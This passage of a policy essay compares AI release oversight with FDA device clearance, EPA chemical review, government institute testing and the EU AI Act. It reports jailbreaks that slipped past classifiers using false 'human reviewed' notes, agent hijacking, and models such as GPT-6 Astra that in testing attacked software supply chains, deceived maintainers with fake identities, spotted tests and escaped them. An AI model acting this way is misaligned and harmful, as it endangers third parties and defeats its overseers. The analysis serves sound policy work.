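However, most cleared devices are never recalled, and cleared devices far outnumber approved ones. In the National Center for Health Research's *Report Blames Speedy FDA Clearance for Medical Device Recalls*, an FDA spokeswoman replied that 80 recalls were a small number in context. Maisel (2011) analysed recalls for the Institute of Medicine in *Public Health Effectiveness of the FDA 510(k) Clearance Process* and estimated that 91.5% of clearances were still free of recalls six years later.

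Dubin and colleagues calculated recall rates for 28,246 cleared devices and 310 approved ones, which they followed for between 2 and 12 years. Companies recalled 10.7% of the cleared devices and 27.1% of the approved ones. Class I recalls, the FDA's category for the most dangerous faults, affected 0.8% of cleared devices and 5.2% of approved ones. After allowing for time on the market, an approved device was 2.7 times as likely as a cleared one to face a recall at any given moment.

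This does not make premarket approval the more dangerous route, because it handles pacemakers and other products whose failure can kill, and the FDA monitors them more closely afterwards. The FDA therefore has more faults to find and a better chance of finding them. A fair test would compare similar devices that went through each route, but similar devices almost never do. Recalls are also an imperfect measure of harm. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall DePuy ASR 300 Acetabular Implant, 58 mm* (2010) records a recall of ASR cups as Class II, the middle category, so a study limited to Class I recalls would not count it.

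Comparisons among cleared devices avoid part of this problem and give better evidence against using faulty predicates. A company can cite a voluntarily recalled device as a predicate unless the FDA or a court has ordered that device off the market. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023) looked at cleared devices with Class I recalls between 2017 and 2021. Of the 127 with identifiable predicates, 56 (44%) had relied on a predicate that itself had a Class I recall. Devices descended from such predicates were 6.4 times as likely to have a later Class I recall as matched devices whose predicates had none.

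A larger dataset suggests a smaller effect. Of 35,176 devices that the FDA cleared between 2003 and 2018, companies had recalled 11.4% by the end of 2020. Devices whose predicates had three or more recalls still open were about 9 percentage points more likely to be recalled. But only 0.8% of devices, or about 280, had such predicates. If roughly a fifth of those devices were recalled, they account for fewer than 60 of some 4,000 recalls. Banning such predicates looks sensible and would affect few devices, but it would not prevent most recalls.

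The Institute of Medicine concluded that 510(k) could not become a real safety review while its standard was similarity to an earlier device. It advised the FDA to collect the information needed for a replacement. It saw no public-health crisis, partly because doctors had used many of the older devices for decades. It also found no data that could settle whether 510(k) helped or hindered innovation. Phillips thought the system was fundamentally sound but short of resources. Shapiro (2014), in *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review*, defended it as the right approach for most devices.

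Congress has not replaced the 510(k) process. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* (Dhawan, Boric and colleagues, 2026) still describes it as the main route to the American market. Of the 3,194 plastic surgery devices in the study, 6.2% were recalled, and 0.3% had a Class I recall. For simple products that change slowly, comparison with an earlier product seems to work tolerably well.

### Substantially equivalent to the last model?

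AI developers might welcome a similar rule. A developer would compare its new model with the previous one and could launch once the regulator found them substantially equivalent. This would avoid repeating months of testing for a minor update, but each part of the 510(k) test would be hard to apply to a new generation of model.

The requirement of the same intended use would exclude almost no models, because people use general-purpose models for nearly everything. Technological characteristics would also be a poor guide. A change of material in a hip implant appears in the design documents, but an AI model can gain abilities through more training without any change in design, so the regulator would have to find the difference by testing. If the new model could plan cyberattacks that its predecessor could not, it would raise the kind of new safety question that rules out clearance by comparison.

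Gradual improvement would cause a different problem. Suppose the predicate helps users complete a dangerous task in 5% of attempts, and the regulator treats a new model as equivalent if its rate is no more than a tenth higher. The next model may score 5.5%, the one after that 6.05%. After *n* versions the permitted rate is

5% × 1.1ⁿ,

which reaches about 13% after ten versions, although every model passed its own comparison. Testers would also struggle to enforce the limit. With 500 attempts on each model, chance alone would often produce a gap of more than half a percentage point between two models with the same true rate.

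A regulator could prevent this drift by comparing every version with one fixed reference model or an absolute limit, rather than with the latest release. It would also need the power to reject a predicate when new evidence appeared. The FDA must accept a device it has cleared as a predicate unless it rescinds the clearance or forces the device off the market. An AI regulator under the same rule could wrongly clear one model and then have to accept it as a predicate for every competitor's model.

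### Clearing updates in advance

Normally a company needs a new 510(k) if it changes a device in a way that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and the company itself decides whether a change meets that standard. This rule suits hardware better than software that its maker retrains every few months. In 2022 Congress therefore wrote into law predetermined change control plans, which let a company describe future changes in its original application and get permission for them in advance.

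In 2024 guidance on devices that use AI, the FDA said a company's plan for changing a device should describe the intended changes, explain how the company will develop and test each one, and assess the benefits and risks. For example, the maker of a tool that finds tumours on X-rays might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners. It would decide in advance which images to test it on, the minimum share of tumours it must find, and what to do if the new version fell short. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the company can release updates that follow it without another application. Changes outside the plan are subject to the ordinary rules.

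When a later device uses an updated product as its predicate, Congress also requires that it be compared with the version the FDA originally cleared, before any changes under the plan. This guards against changes accumulating from one device to the next.

For frontier models, such a plan could cover repairs to safeguards. In the invented case, a plan agreed beforehand could allow a developer that had a fix for the bypass by day 25 to install it and launch on day 30. The new classifier would have to block the attack, still pass the earlier safeguard tests and leave the model's weights unchanged. The regulator would have to keep some of the tests secret, because a developer that knew them all could tune the fix to pass them.

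The same approach would not work for a new generation of models. A company can plan to retrain an X-ray tool because it knows what the tool should do afterwards. Developers often learn what a larger model can do only by testing it, so they cannot list its new abilities in advance or promise to limit their effects.

### New chemicals before 2016

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) the job of reviewing new industrial chemicals. A company had to notify the EPA at least 90 days before making or importing one, and the EPA could extend the period to 180 days. If the agency did nothing in that time, the company could start. This was notification with a waiting period, as in the 1938 drug law and American merger control.

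The EPA often had little evidence to justify demanding tests or restricting a chemical. Companies had to submit any safety data they had, but the law did not require them to generate new data. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2005 that only about 15% of notices contained health or safety test data. EPA scientists usually estimated a chemical's dangers from similar chemicals. When the agency knew too little about a chemical, it could demand tests or restrict the chemical only if it found that the chemical might present an unreasonable risk or that many people would be exposed to it. If the company objected to a proposed order, the EPA had to ask a court to enforce a restriction.

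GAO found that the EPA's reviews had led to some action to reduce the risks of about 3,500 of the 32,000 new chemicals that companies had submitted since 1979, or 11%. Companies often accepted restrictions voluntarily. For most of the remaining chemicals, the EPA never had to state publicly that they were safe, so outsiders could not easily tell whether it had found a chemical harmless, lacked the evidence to object or run out of time.

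### From a deadline to a finding

The Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act, which took effect in June 2016, kept the 90-day notice period but changed what happens when it ends.

| Question | Law of 1976 | Since June 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| What must the EPA do? | Nothing, unless it wants to intervene | Make a finding on every new chemical |
| What if there is too little information? | The company may start unless the EPA meets the conditions for an order | The EPA must issue an order that restricts or bars the chemical |
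| What if the EPA misses the deadline? | The company may start | The company must wait, and the EPA owes it a refund of its fee |

The EPA can find that a chemical presents an unreasonable risk, may present one, or is not likely to present one. It can also find that it has too little information to judge. The company can start without restrictions only if the EPA finds that an unreasonable risk is not likely. Otherwise the EPA must limit the chemical, for instance by requiring protective equipment for workers, or prohibit it until the company supplies more test results. The agency cannot consider costs when it judges the risk.

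Congress applied the new rule immediately, including to notices the EPA was already reviewing. By early 2017 the agency had more than 600 cases under review, about twice its normal load. It announced in August 2017 that it had cleared the backlog, but the delays continued. GAO reported in 2023 that the EPA had typically finished fewer than 10% of these reviews within 90 days from 2017 to 2022. GAO attributed the missed deadlines partly to the EPA's poor staff planning.

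The refund puts little pressure on the agency. The EPA set the standard fee at $37,000 in 2024, which is small compared with the cost of delaying a valuable product. Companies can also agree to suspend the review period while they answer questions, and many do because they may otherwise receive a stricter order. Frances Kelsey gained time to review thalidomide in a similar way, but she had to act before each deadline. Since 2016, the EPA has been able to hold up a chemical just by leaving its case undecided.

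Restrictions became much more common, but their frequency depended on who ran the agency. At first, the EPA issued orders when it saw a possible risk in uses that the company did not intend but others might adopt. From late 2017, it more often cleared the intended use and wrote a separate rule requiring notice before anyone used the chemical differently. In 2021, under a new administration but the same statute, it abandoned that practice and also stopped assuming that employers would adequately protect workers.

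Chemical companies argue that the delays can harm health and the environment too. About 62,000 chemicals were already in use when the EPA compiled its first inventory under the 1976 law, and they stayed on the market without a review like the one new chemicals face. If the EPA takes two years to review a safer solvent, factories keep using the old one. Nobody has a good estimate of the harm from such wrong refusals, or a reliable count of the injuries that the new restrictions have prevented. The record therefore shows that reviews became slower and stricter, but not whether the public gained overall.

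The change in the silence rule cannot explain all of the delay. Congress also required a written finding for every chemical, barred the EPA from considering costs when judging risk and told it to consider vulnerable groups, all of which made each review longer. But because of the rule change, a shortage of reviewers now made companies wait, whereas before 2016 it could let chemicals reach the market with less scrutiny.

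The same arithmetic would apply to AI. Suppose developers submit 12 frontier models a year and the regulator has enough experts to review 8. If developers may release a model when the regulator hasn't responded by the deadline, four models a year are released without a full review. If they must wait for a decision, the queue grows by four a year, and after two years a newly submitted model would wait a year for its review to begin. By then, the developer would probably have trained its successor. A legislature that chooses the stricter rule therefore has to pay for more reviewers, and it would do better to hire them before the rule takes effect than to start with the old caseload and a new test, as the EPA did.

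## Testing by the UK and US government institutes: findings as advice

UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), are government institutes that test frontier models before release, but neither can block a release. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency.

### Access by agreement

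Both institutes depend on developers to give them unreleased models. Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI were among the companies that agreed to collaborate on safety evaluations around the time of the Bletchley summit in November 2023, according to the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). By February 2024, AISI had begun testing models before their release. In April 2024, it agreed with the US institute to test models jointly and share access to them.

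In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum with CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive major new models before and after their public release and would work with UK AISI to suggest safety improvements. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes the memoranda as not legally binding.

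CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. It had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to match the commerce secretary's instructions and the administration's AI plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supply model versions with weakened or missing safeguards, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. Executive Order 14409, issued soon afterwards, kept such testing voluntary, while OpenAI called for compulsory tests by CAISI, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*.

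NIST's announcements mention no minimum testing period and no duty to wait for the results. In practice, testing time varies widely. UK AISI worked on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse for about three months in 2025. OpenAI acknowledged that the institute had too little time for a deep analysis when it studied how easily a developer could monitor GPT-6 Astra's reasoning, and that it could not complete its tests of the model working as an agent.

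The institutes report to their governments as well as to the developers. CAISI runs the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts from several US agencies who may take part in evaluations and comment on the results. UK AISI is part of the British science and technology department, and the UK government uses its published findings to inform policy. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* gives the work two purposes: to help governments understand the risks of AI and to help developers secure their systems.

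The institutes can test an open-weight model without the developer's agreement, because anyone can download it. In July 2026 they published a joint assessment of the hacking skills of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. But without the developer's agreement, the institutes can start testing only after the weights have been released and can no longer be recalled.

### Safeguards that developers repaired

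In May 2025 UK AISI began attacking the safeguards meant to stop OpenAI's models from helping with biological weapons. The testers were looking for universal jailbreaks, which work on many forbidden requests without being redesigned for each one. OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, while this work was under way.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the access the company gave the testers. The testers received prototypes of the safeguards, models with some guardrails removed, and the written reasoning of the monitor models that check conversations for misuse. OpenAI also switched off some protections so that the testers could attack others separately, and it stopped its systems from banning their accounts. The testers would attack a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and the testers would attack it again. The two teams met about once a week.

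UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of vulnerabilities. Some described product settings that let harmful material in or out without triggering moderation, and OpenAI changed those settings. It also used the universal jailbreaks UK AISI had found to test and improve its monitors. By the end of testing, UK AISI could still find such jailbreaks, but only with sophisticated techniques and after setting off many moderation flags, so an ordinary attacker would probably have lost their account before finding one.

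Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar work on its Constitutional Classifiers, programs that detect and block jailbreaks. Both institutes tested several versions of them on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release. The testers got material past the classifiers by adding notes that falsely claimed a human had already reviewed it, and Anthropic patched that weakness. They also encoded a harmful exchange in a way that escaped detection, and Anthropic restructured its safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack.

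Anthropic says that testers found weaknesses both before and after deployment, but does not date each one. Its account is therefore good evidence that the institutes' findings changed its safeguards, but weaker evidence that any particular change came before a launch. OpenAI's account has clearer dates, and they show that the cycle of attack and repair had been running for two months before the first of its two launches.

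Both accounts also come from companies that chose what to publish, and a developer that had ignored a serious finding would have little reason to disclose it. NIST gives no breakdown of what developers changed after CAISI's evaluations, so outsiders cannot calculate how often advice leads to a fix.

### Results that came after launch

CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, which can browse websites and operate a computer for its user. It used that access to learn how the system worked, and later attacked the released version. The testers found two security flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker because other protections blocked them. They then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker gives an AI agent instructions that divert it from its user's task.

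The combined attack worked about half the time. Under certain conditions, it would have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them, so fixing them before the launch would hardly have delayed it. CAISI found them after the launch, when customers were already using the product.

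OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. UK AISI reported on 28 September that in simulations the model carried out unauthorized supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models, a problem that a developer could not fix in a day. A supply-chain attack corrupts software that other people's programs depend on.

The worry behind the test had a precedent. UK AISI had disclosed in August that agents in one of its own cyber evaluations took sustained, unauthorized action against real people and organizations. It later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack in that incident.

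For the Astra test, UK AISI built simulations of difficult hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Other AI models generated all the responses, so Astra could not reach any real system. Astra wrote malicious code for open-source projects outside its assignment, created fake identities to deceive their developers, and made honest contributions first to win trust. According to OpenAI, it behaved like this in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

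Clearer instructions cut the rate from 12% to 0.4%, which is useful for customers to know. Even the lower rate would produce about four attacks in 1,000 similar tasks if Astra behaved the same way outside the simulation. It might behave differently, because it often considered whether its surroundings were fake and sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in them. The result is much less alarming if Astra attacks only targets that it correctly believes are simulated. However, UK AISI pointed out that models from other companies had wrongly called real surroundings simulated before they took unauthorized action. UK AISI was still running experiments on this question when OpenAI launched the model.

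The report of 28 September came too late to influence the launch, but OpenAI already knew the main result and summarized it in the system card on launch day. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and the company's leaders decided that the safeguards were sufficient. One safeguard is a monitor that reads Astra's reasoning and actions and can pause a conversation if it detects serious misbehaviour, although some harm may occur first. OpenAI describes the monitor as an extension of one it already used internally, so it is hard to tell whether UK AISI's finding changed anything.

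The later report mattered more to outsiders. In *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, the software security company Socket calls the evaluation especially relevant to open-source maintainers. They could be targets even if they had never used Astra, and they had no say in its release.

UK AISI and its American counterpart published their joint pre-deployment evaluation of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024, after Anthropic had released the model in October. A developer that receives findings privately before launch can act on them, but customers cannot use them to decide whether to wait before adopting the model.

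### Company rules that give advice force

A finding has more influence if the developer has promised in advance to act on it. For models with Astra's hacking skills, OpenAI requires safeguards that robustly prevent attackers from using the model against well-protected critical systems. If testers show that the safeguards fail to do this, OpenAI has to improve them or break its own rule. OpenAI also introduced what it calls blocking evaluations, which test a model's behaviour before staff may use the model widely. While preparing Astra, it paused internal work that did not meet the new requirements until that work complied.

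In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the public release of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, attributed the decision to tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope. UK AISI had found a similar failing in the original Astra, which OpenAI released. The two decisions may be consistent, since the newer model may have behaved worse or had more dangerous abilities. But outsiders cannot easily check whether it did, because OpenAI designed the tests and judged the results.

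The GPT-6.1 decision is still evidence for the advisory approach, because a company with strong commercial reasons to launch held a model back because of a test result. The weakness of relying on company rules is that a company can change them.

Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which links its models' capabilities to the safeguards they need, in February 2026. It had earlier pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company dropped this pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy puts more weight on published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

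Anthropic's reasoning is understandable, because a company that stops alone may lose its place to a less careful rival. But if two developers are level, and both lack adequate safeguards and follow this rule, both will continue because neither has a significant lead. They will do so even if each would gladly pause as long as the other did. A private rule cannot solve this problem, because it binds only the company that wrote it. Advice from a government institute cannot solve it either, because each developer can ignore the advice for fear that the other will.

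### How far advice can be trusted

Developers have good reason to show an adviser things they would prefer to keep from a regulator. Anthropic gave government testers models with no safeguards, a list of known vulnerabilities, details of how its safeguards fit together, and live scores from its classifiers. A company that feared being refused approval might hand over only what the law required, after its lawyers had reviewed it. Regulators can also get detailed information by requiring it, as the FDA does from drug makers. But a law has to specify what companies must supply, and in 2026 the most useful evidence about a new model was often something nobody had thought to ask for a year earlier.

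Advice is also fast, because testers can describe a weakness to an engineer the day they find it, without first building a legal case or waiting for a review to end. Anthropic and the institutes communicated daily during critical phases. Advice suits a product that changes every week, since a formal application would soon be out of date.

Another argument for treating findings as advice is that an approval might persuade hospitals and banks that the government had vouched for a model when its testers had examined only a few dangers. Institutes in different countries also use different methods, and Raconteur reports that some critics therefore reject the tests as a basis for declaring a model safe or unsafe. Giving advice instead of approval reduces the risk of false assurance but does not remove it, because a company can still quote favourable findings, as OpenAI did when it reported UK AISI's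 view that the company's biological safeguards had become substantially stronger.

The drawbacks begin with time. Suppose a team needs four weeks on average to find a certain flaw and has the same chance of finding it at any moment. Its probability of finding the flaw within *t* weeks is

1 − *e*^(−*t*/4).

The team has about a 95% chance of success with twelve weeks, but only about 10% with three days. Apollo Research, a private organization that tests models for deception, had three days with Astra. Apollo believed that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way, partly because the window was short and partly because Astra often recognized that it was being tested. A developer can therefore truthfully announce that outsiders tested its model and found little, even when they had little chance of finding more.

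Developers also have no duty to respond to the findings. An institute that objects too publicly risks losing access to the company's next model, which gives it a reason to soften its reports. Access depends on the government's priorities too, as CAISI's renegotiated agreements show.

Handing over an unprotected model is itself risky, because the tests can go wrong. After the August incident, UK AISI changed the security of its testing environment and acknowledged that more work remained. Any government that asks for deeper access has to be able to contain the model it receives.

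Judging from these cases, advice seems to work best when a weakness is easy to fix and embarrassing to leave, such as a wrong setting or a gap in a classifier. Advice is weaker when the fix means retraining the model, removing a valuable ability or missing a launch date, because the developer then has to give up a lot to protect people who are mostly not its customers.

### Comply or explain

A government could leave the decision with the developer but adopt a "comply or explain" rule, which would require the developer to publish a reasoned answer to each finding before launch. Companies listed in London already have a similar rule for corporate governance, under which they follow the provisions of a national code or state publicly why they have not.

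The testers of an AI model would send its developer a numbered list of findings. If the developer accepted a finding, it would describe the fix and let the testers retry the attack. If it rejected one, it would have to explain why, for example by showing that the attack took experts 300 hours and gave them nothing they could not find elsewhere. The testers could publish a short reply. The developer would face legal penalties for releasing the model without answering or for giving a false answer, but not for giving reasons the testers found unconvincing.

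OpenAI's system card for Astra reports UK AISI's findings, including the unfavourable ones, and gives the company's general reasons for thinking the safeguards are sufficient. A full answer would also have stated whether OpenAI accepted the supply-chain finding, what it had changed as a result, and what rate of such behaviour it would consider too high to release the model.

In the invented case, the developer could close the bypass before day 30, have the testers confirm the repair and publish that result. It could also launch without closing the bypass, but it would have to sign an explanation. If attackers then used the bypass against a hospital, that explanation could become evidence in court of what the developer had known. This legal risk might change more decisions than the publicity would.

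The developer could not safely publish its full answer on day 30, because a precise description of a bypass that still works would help attackers. The testers would need the full answer at once, but the public would get only a summary until the developer had repaired the weakness. Companies might also learn to write stock explanations that reveal nothing. Empty answers would be easier to spot if companies had to give figures, such as the number of attempts, the hours of expert work and the success rate after the repair.

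A badly drafted rule requiring developers to answer findings would reward them for allowing less testing, because they would have fewer findings to answer. The law would therefore need to guarantee a minimum period of access and specify what happens when a finding arrives the day before launch. It could let the developer launch on time but require an answer within a week. Serious findings could instead delay the launch by a few days, though the rule would then begin to resemble notification with a waiting period.

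## The EU AI Act: report to the regulator, then launch

OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to send an EU regulator a written justification for releasing each of their most capable models. The regulator does not have to reply before the launch, so the EU's AI Act of 2024 follows the notification model without a waiting period. Developers must test these models, reduce their risks and report to the European Commission, the EU's executive body, but they do not need its permission to release them.

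### Notice during training

The Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", broadly the frontier models that could cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will. Developers normally know well in advance because, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* explains, they plan large training runs carefully and set aside the computing power beforehand. A data centre that performs 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second would cross the threshold after 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, so its owner could calculate the date before starting.

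The notice can therefore reach the Commission months before launch. It must show that the model meets the threshold, but it doesn't have to include test results, because the model may not be finished yet.

A developer whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that the model poses no systemic risk. The developer carries the burden of proof, and the model stays in the group if the Commission finds the arguments too weak. The Commission can also add a model on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. The developer of a model added this way can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only if it has new reasons.

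The threshold may soon cover more models than the regulator can study closely. The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety code for these models assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. In a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold of 10²⁵ operations within a few years.

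### The developer judges its own risks

Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate the model, including by attacking it as an adversary would, and to assess and reduce its systemic risks. The developer must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024), a law firm's guide, says the developer must evaluate the model before first placing it on the EU market and may use its own testers or independent ones.

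The European Commission (2025) published the Code of Practice a year before enforcement began. The Code describes in detail one way to meet these duties, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that companies may choose others. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Code, while Meta refused when it came out.

A signatory writes a safety framework that defines levels of risk and states which ones it will accept. Before launch, it identifies the model's systemic risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. It promises to go ahead only once it considers the risks acceptable. This promise resembles an approval rule, except that the developer sets the standard and decides whether its model meets it.

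The Code also allows a comparison like the one American device makers use. If a signatory considers a model "similarly safe or safer" compared with a suitable reference model, it can skip some later work, such as updating its report every six months. The developer only has to send the regulator its reasons, whereas a device maker needs its regulator to agree with the comparison.

It is less clear whether developers must use outside testers. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for the Act, told journalists that it obliges developers of very capable models to use them, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Steptoe reads the Act as leaving the choice to the developer. The Code is closer to Virkkunen's view, but it allows exceptions, and a signatory that uses no outside testers must justify this in its report. A company that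 has not signed the Code could reasonably argue that it has no such duty.

### What the AI Office receives, and when

Signatories send a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report must contain:

- a description of the model, how the company trained it and how it is meant to behave, including its standing instructions
- a detailed justification for accepting the remaining risks, and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail
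- the relevant test results, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test
- the safeguards and their limitations
- any available reports from outside testers
- the company's plans for developing the model over the next six months.

The list of conditions could be especially useful to a regulator. For example, a company might write that the risk of cyber misuse is acceptable as long as nobody without expert skills can get past the safeguards. If an amateur later did so, the AI Office could hold the company to that reasoning, and the company would have to update the report.

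| Document | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Notice that the model meets the threshold | Two weeks after the model meets it, or after the developer learns that it will |
| Safety framework | Five business days after the company confirms it, which it must do at least two weeks before launch |
| Model Report | By the time of launch |
| Full Model Report, if delayed | Up to 15 business days later, provided the company sends an interim report without delay and the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith |
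| Updated Model Report | Five business days after the company confirms the update; for its most capable models, normally at least every six months |

None of these deadlines gives the AI Office time to decide anything before launch. The two weeks between the framework and the launch come closest to a waiting period, but they start when the company itself confirms the framework, and the AI Office may not receive it until a week before launch. The framework also describes the company's procedures rather than the new model's test results.

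The Act itself sets a deadline only for the notice in the table's first row. The other deadlines come from the Code, so they do not bind a company that has not signed it. Such a company must still keep technical documentation, but the Act requires it to hand this over only when the AI Office asks.

In the invented case, a signatory could launch on day 30 and send its Model Report the same day. If the AI Office accepted a delay, the full report, including the test results and the testers' own report, could arrive around day 51. The interim report would have to explain why the developer considered the risk acceptable and whether outside testers had influenced its decision. The AI Office might therefore see the detailed evidence of the bypass only after customers had been using the model for three weeks.

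### Powers after launch

No article of the AI Act makes an evaluation by the Commission a required step before launch, and the Act generally excludes research and testing that take place before a model reaches the market. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Commission could evaluate models before release, which could mislead readers about the Act's requirements.

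The Commission normally begins by asking the developer for information. Article 91 lets it demand documents and any further information it needs to check whether the developer is complying. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, each request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the deadline and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

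If the answers are not enough, Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The Office can also start an evaluation to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after an alert from the scientific panel. The developer must give access to the model and possibly to its source code.

Article 93 lets the Commission require the developer to add safeguards, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The Commission can require new safeguards against a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The article does not expressly set that condition for withdrawal, but a developer would probably argue in court that the harsher measure needs at least as much evidence. The AI Office may hold talks with the developer first, and the Commission can make any commitments the developer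 offers legally binding.

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum is €1.2 billion, or about 11 days' revenue. A developer racing a rival might be willing to risk the fine for submitting a misleading report. A withdrawal order would be a greater threat, because the developer would lose its European sales for as long as the order lasted.

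### The first months of enforcement

The Commission could use these powers from 2 August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. Mätzler's date is probably more reliable because his firm represents model developers. In some requests, the Commission asked leading developers about safety, outside testing and how they monitor models after release. It sent others to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

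The AI Office called its letters "simple" requests for information. According to Mondaq, companies may ignore simple requests about AI systems (the applications built on models). But Article 91 requires developers of general-purpose models to supply what the Commission asks for. All the companies had answered by early November, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*.

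By then the Commission had a more urgent problem. In July, about 700 OpenAI agents undergoing a security test had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's models had also attacked outside organizations during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test.

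Some lawyers think the Act covers only models already on the market. In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official replies that the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market. If a court rejected that reading, the Commission would have little authority over attacks by escaped models. Even if a court accepted it, the Commission would have authority only after a model had escaped. Signatories of the Code can less easily make the lawyers' argument, because they promised to assess risks throughout development.

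On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more detailed questions. It asked how many incidents had occurred, which models had caused them, which had affected Europe and what the companies had since changed. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Virkkunen told ECO that both companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing, which limits what a duty to notify can reveal.

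Several news outlets called this an investigation, but on 9 November Virkkunen still described investigations as a possible next step. By early December 2026 the Commission had not announced an Article 92 evaluation of any model or an order restricting one.

Four months is too short to show that the powers do not work, but the regulator can move more slowly than the companies. It sent its detailed questions almost four months after the attack on Hugging Face, and by then OpenAI had begun to release GPT-6 Astra.

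The AI Office may start getting evidence earlier. The European Commission's *Call for participants* invited experts to a workshop in January 2027 on embedded evaluation, in which independent testers work inside a company for an extended period with access similar to that of its employees. The organizers want advice on who should qualify as a tester, what access testers need and when a company may redact their findings. Embedded testers could find a weakness months before launch, but the developer could still release the model without fixing it.

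### When a recall comes too late

The EU relies heavily on correcting mistakes after release. This can work for a model that runs only on the developer's servers, but not for copies of published or stolen weights.

A simple calculation shows the difference. Suppose a model would cause harm at a steady rate over a useful life of *L* weeks, and the Commission has it withdrawn after *t* weeks. If a fraction *c* of the harm comes from private copies that the order cannot reach, the order prevents

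(1 − *c*) × (1 − *t*/*L*)

of the total harm. For a hosted model with no private copies and a useful life of two years, an order after six months prevents 75% of the harm. If 90% of the harm comes from private copies, the same order prevents only 7.5%. Acting after one week would raise the first figure to 99%, but the second only to about 10%. Faster enforcement is therefore no substitute for a decision before publication.

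Withdrawing a hosted model has limits too. It does not repair computers that attackers have already broken into or erase dangerous instructions that users have saved. The order also covers only the EU market, so if the developer keeps selling the model elsewhere, criminals outside Europe can still use it against a hospital in Lisbon.

One solution would be for the law to let a developer offer a new model through its own servers immediately, but require, say, 60 days' notice before the developer publishes the weights. The regulator would then have some evidence from real use before the release became irreversible. The wait would delay researchers and small companies that rely on open weights, and the rule would not address theft of the weights. The Code requires signatories to protect their weights, but that duty ends once they publish them.

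### Knowledge without a verdict

Unlike the EPA with a new chemical, the AI Office doesn't have to respond to a Model Report or sign a statement that the risk is acceptable. This avoids queues like the EPA's and makes false assurance less likely.

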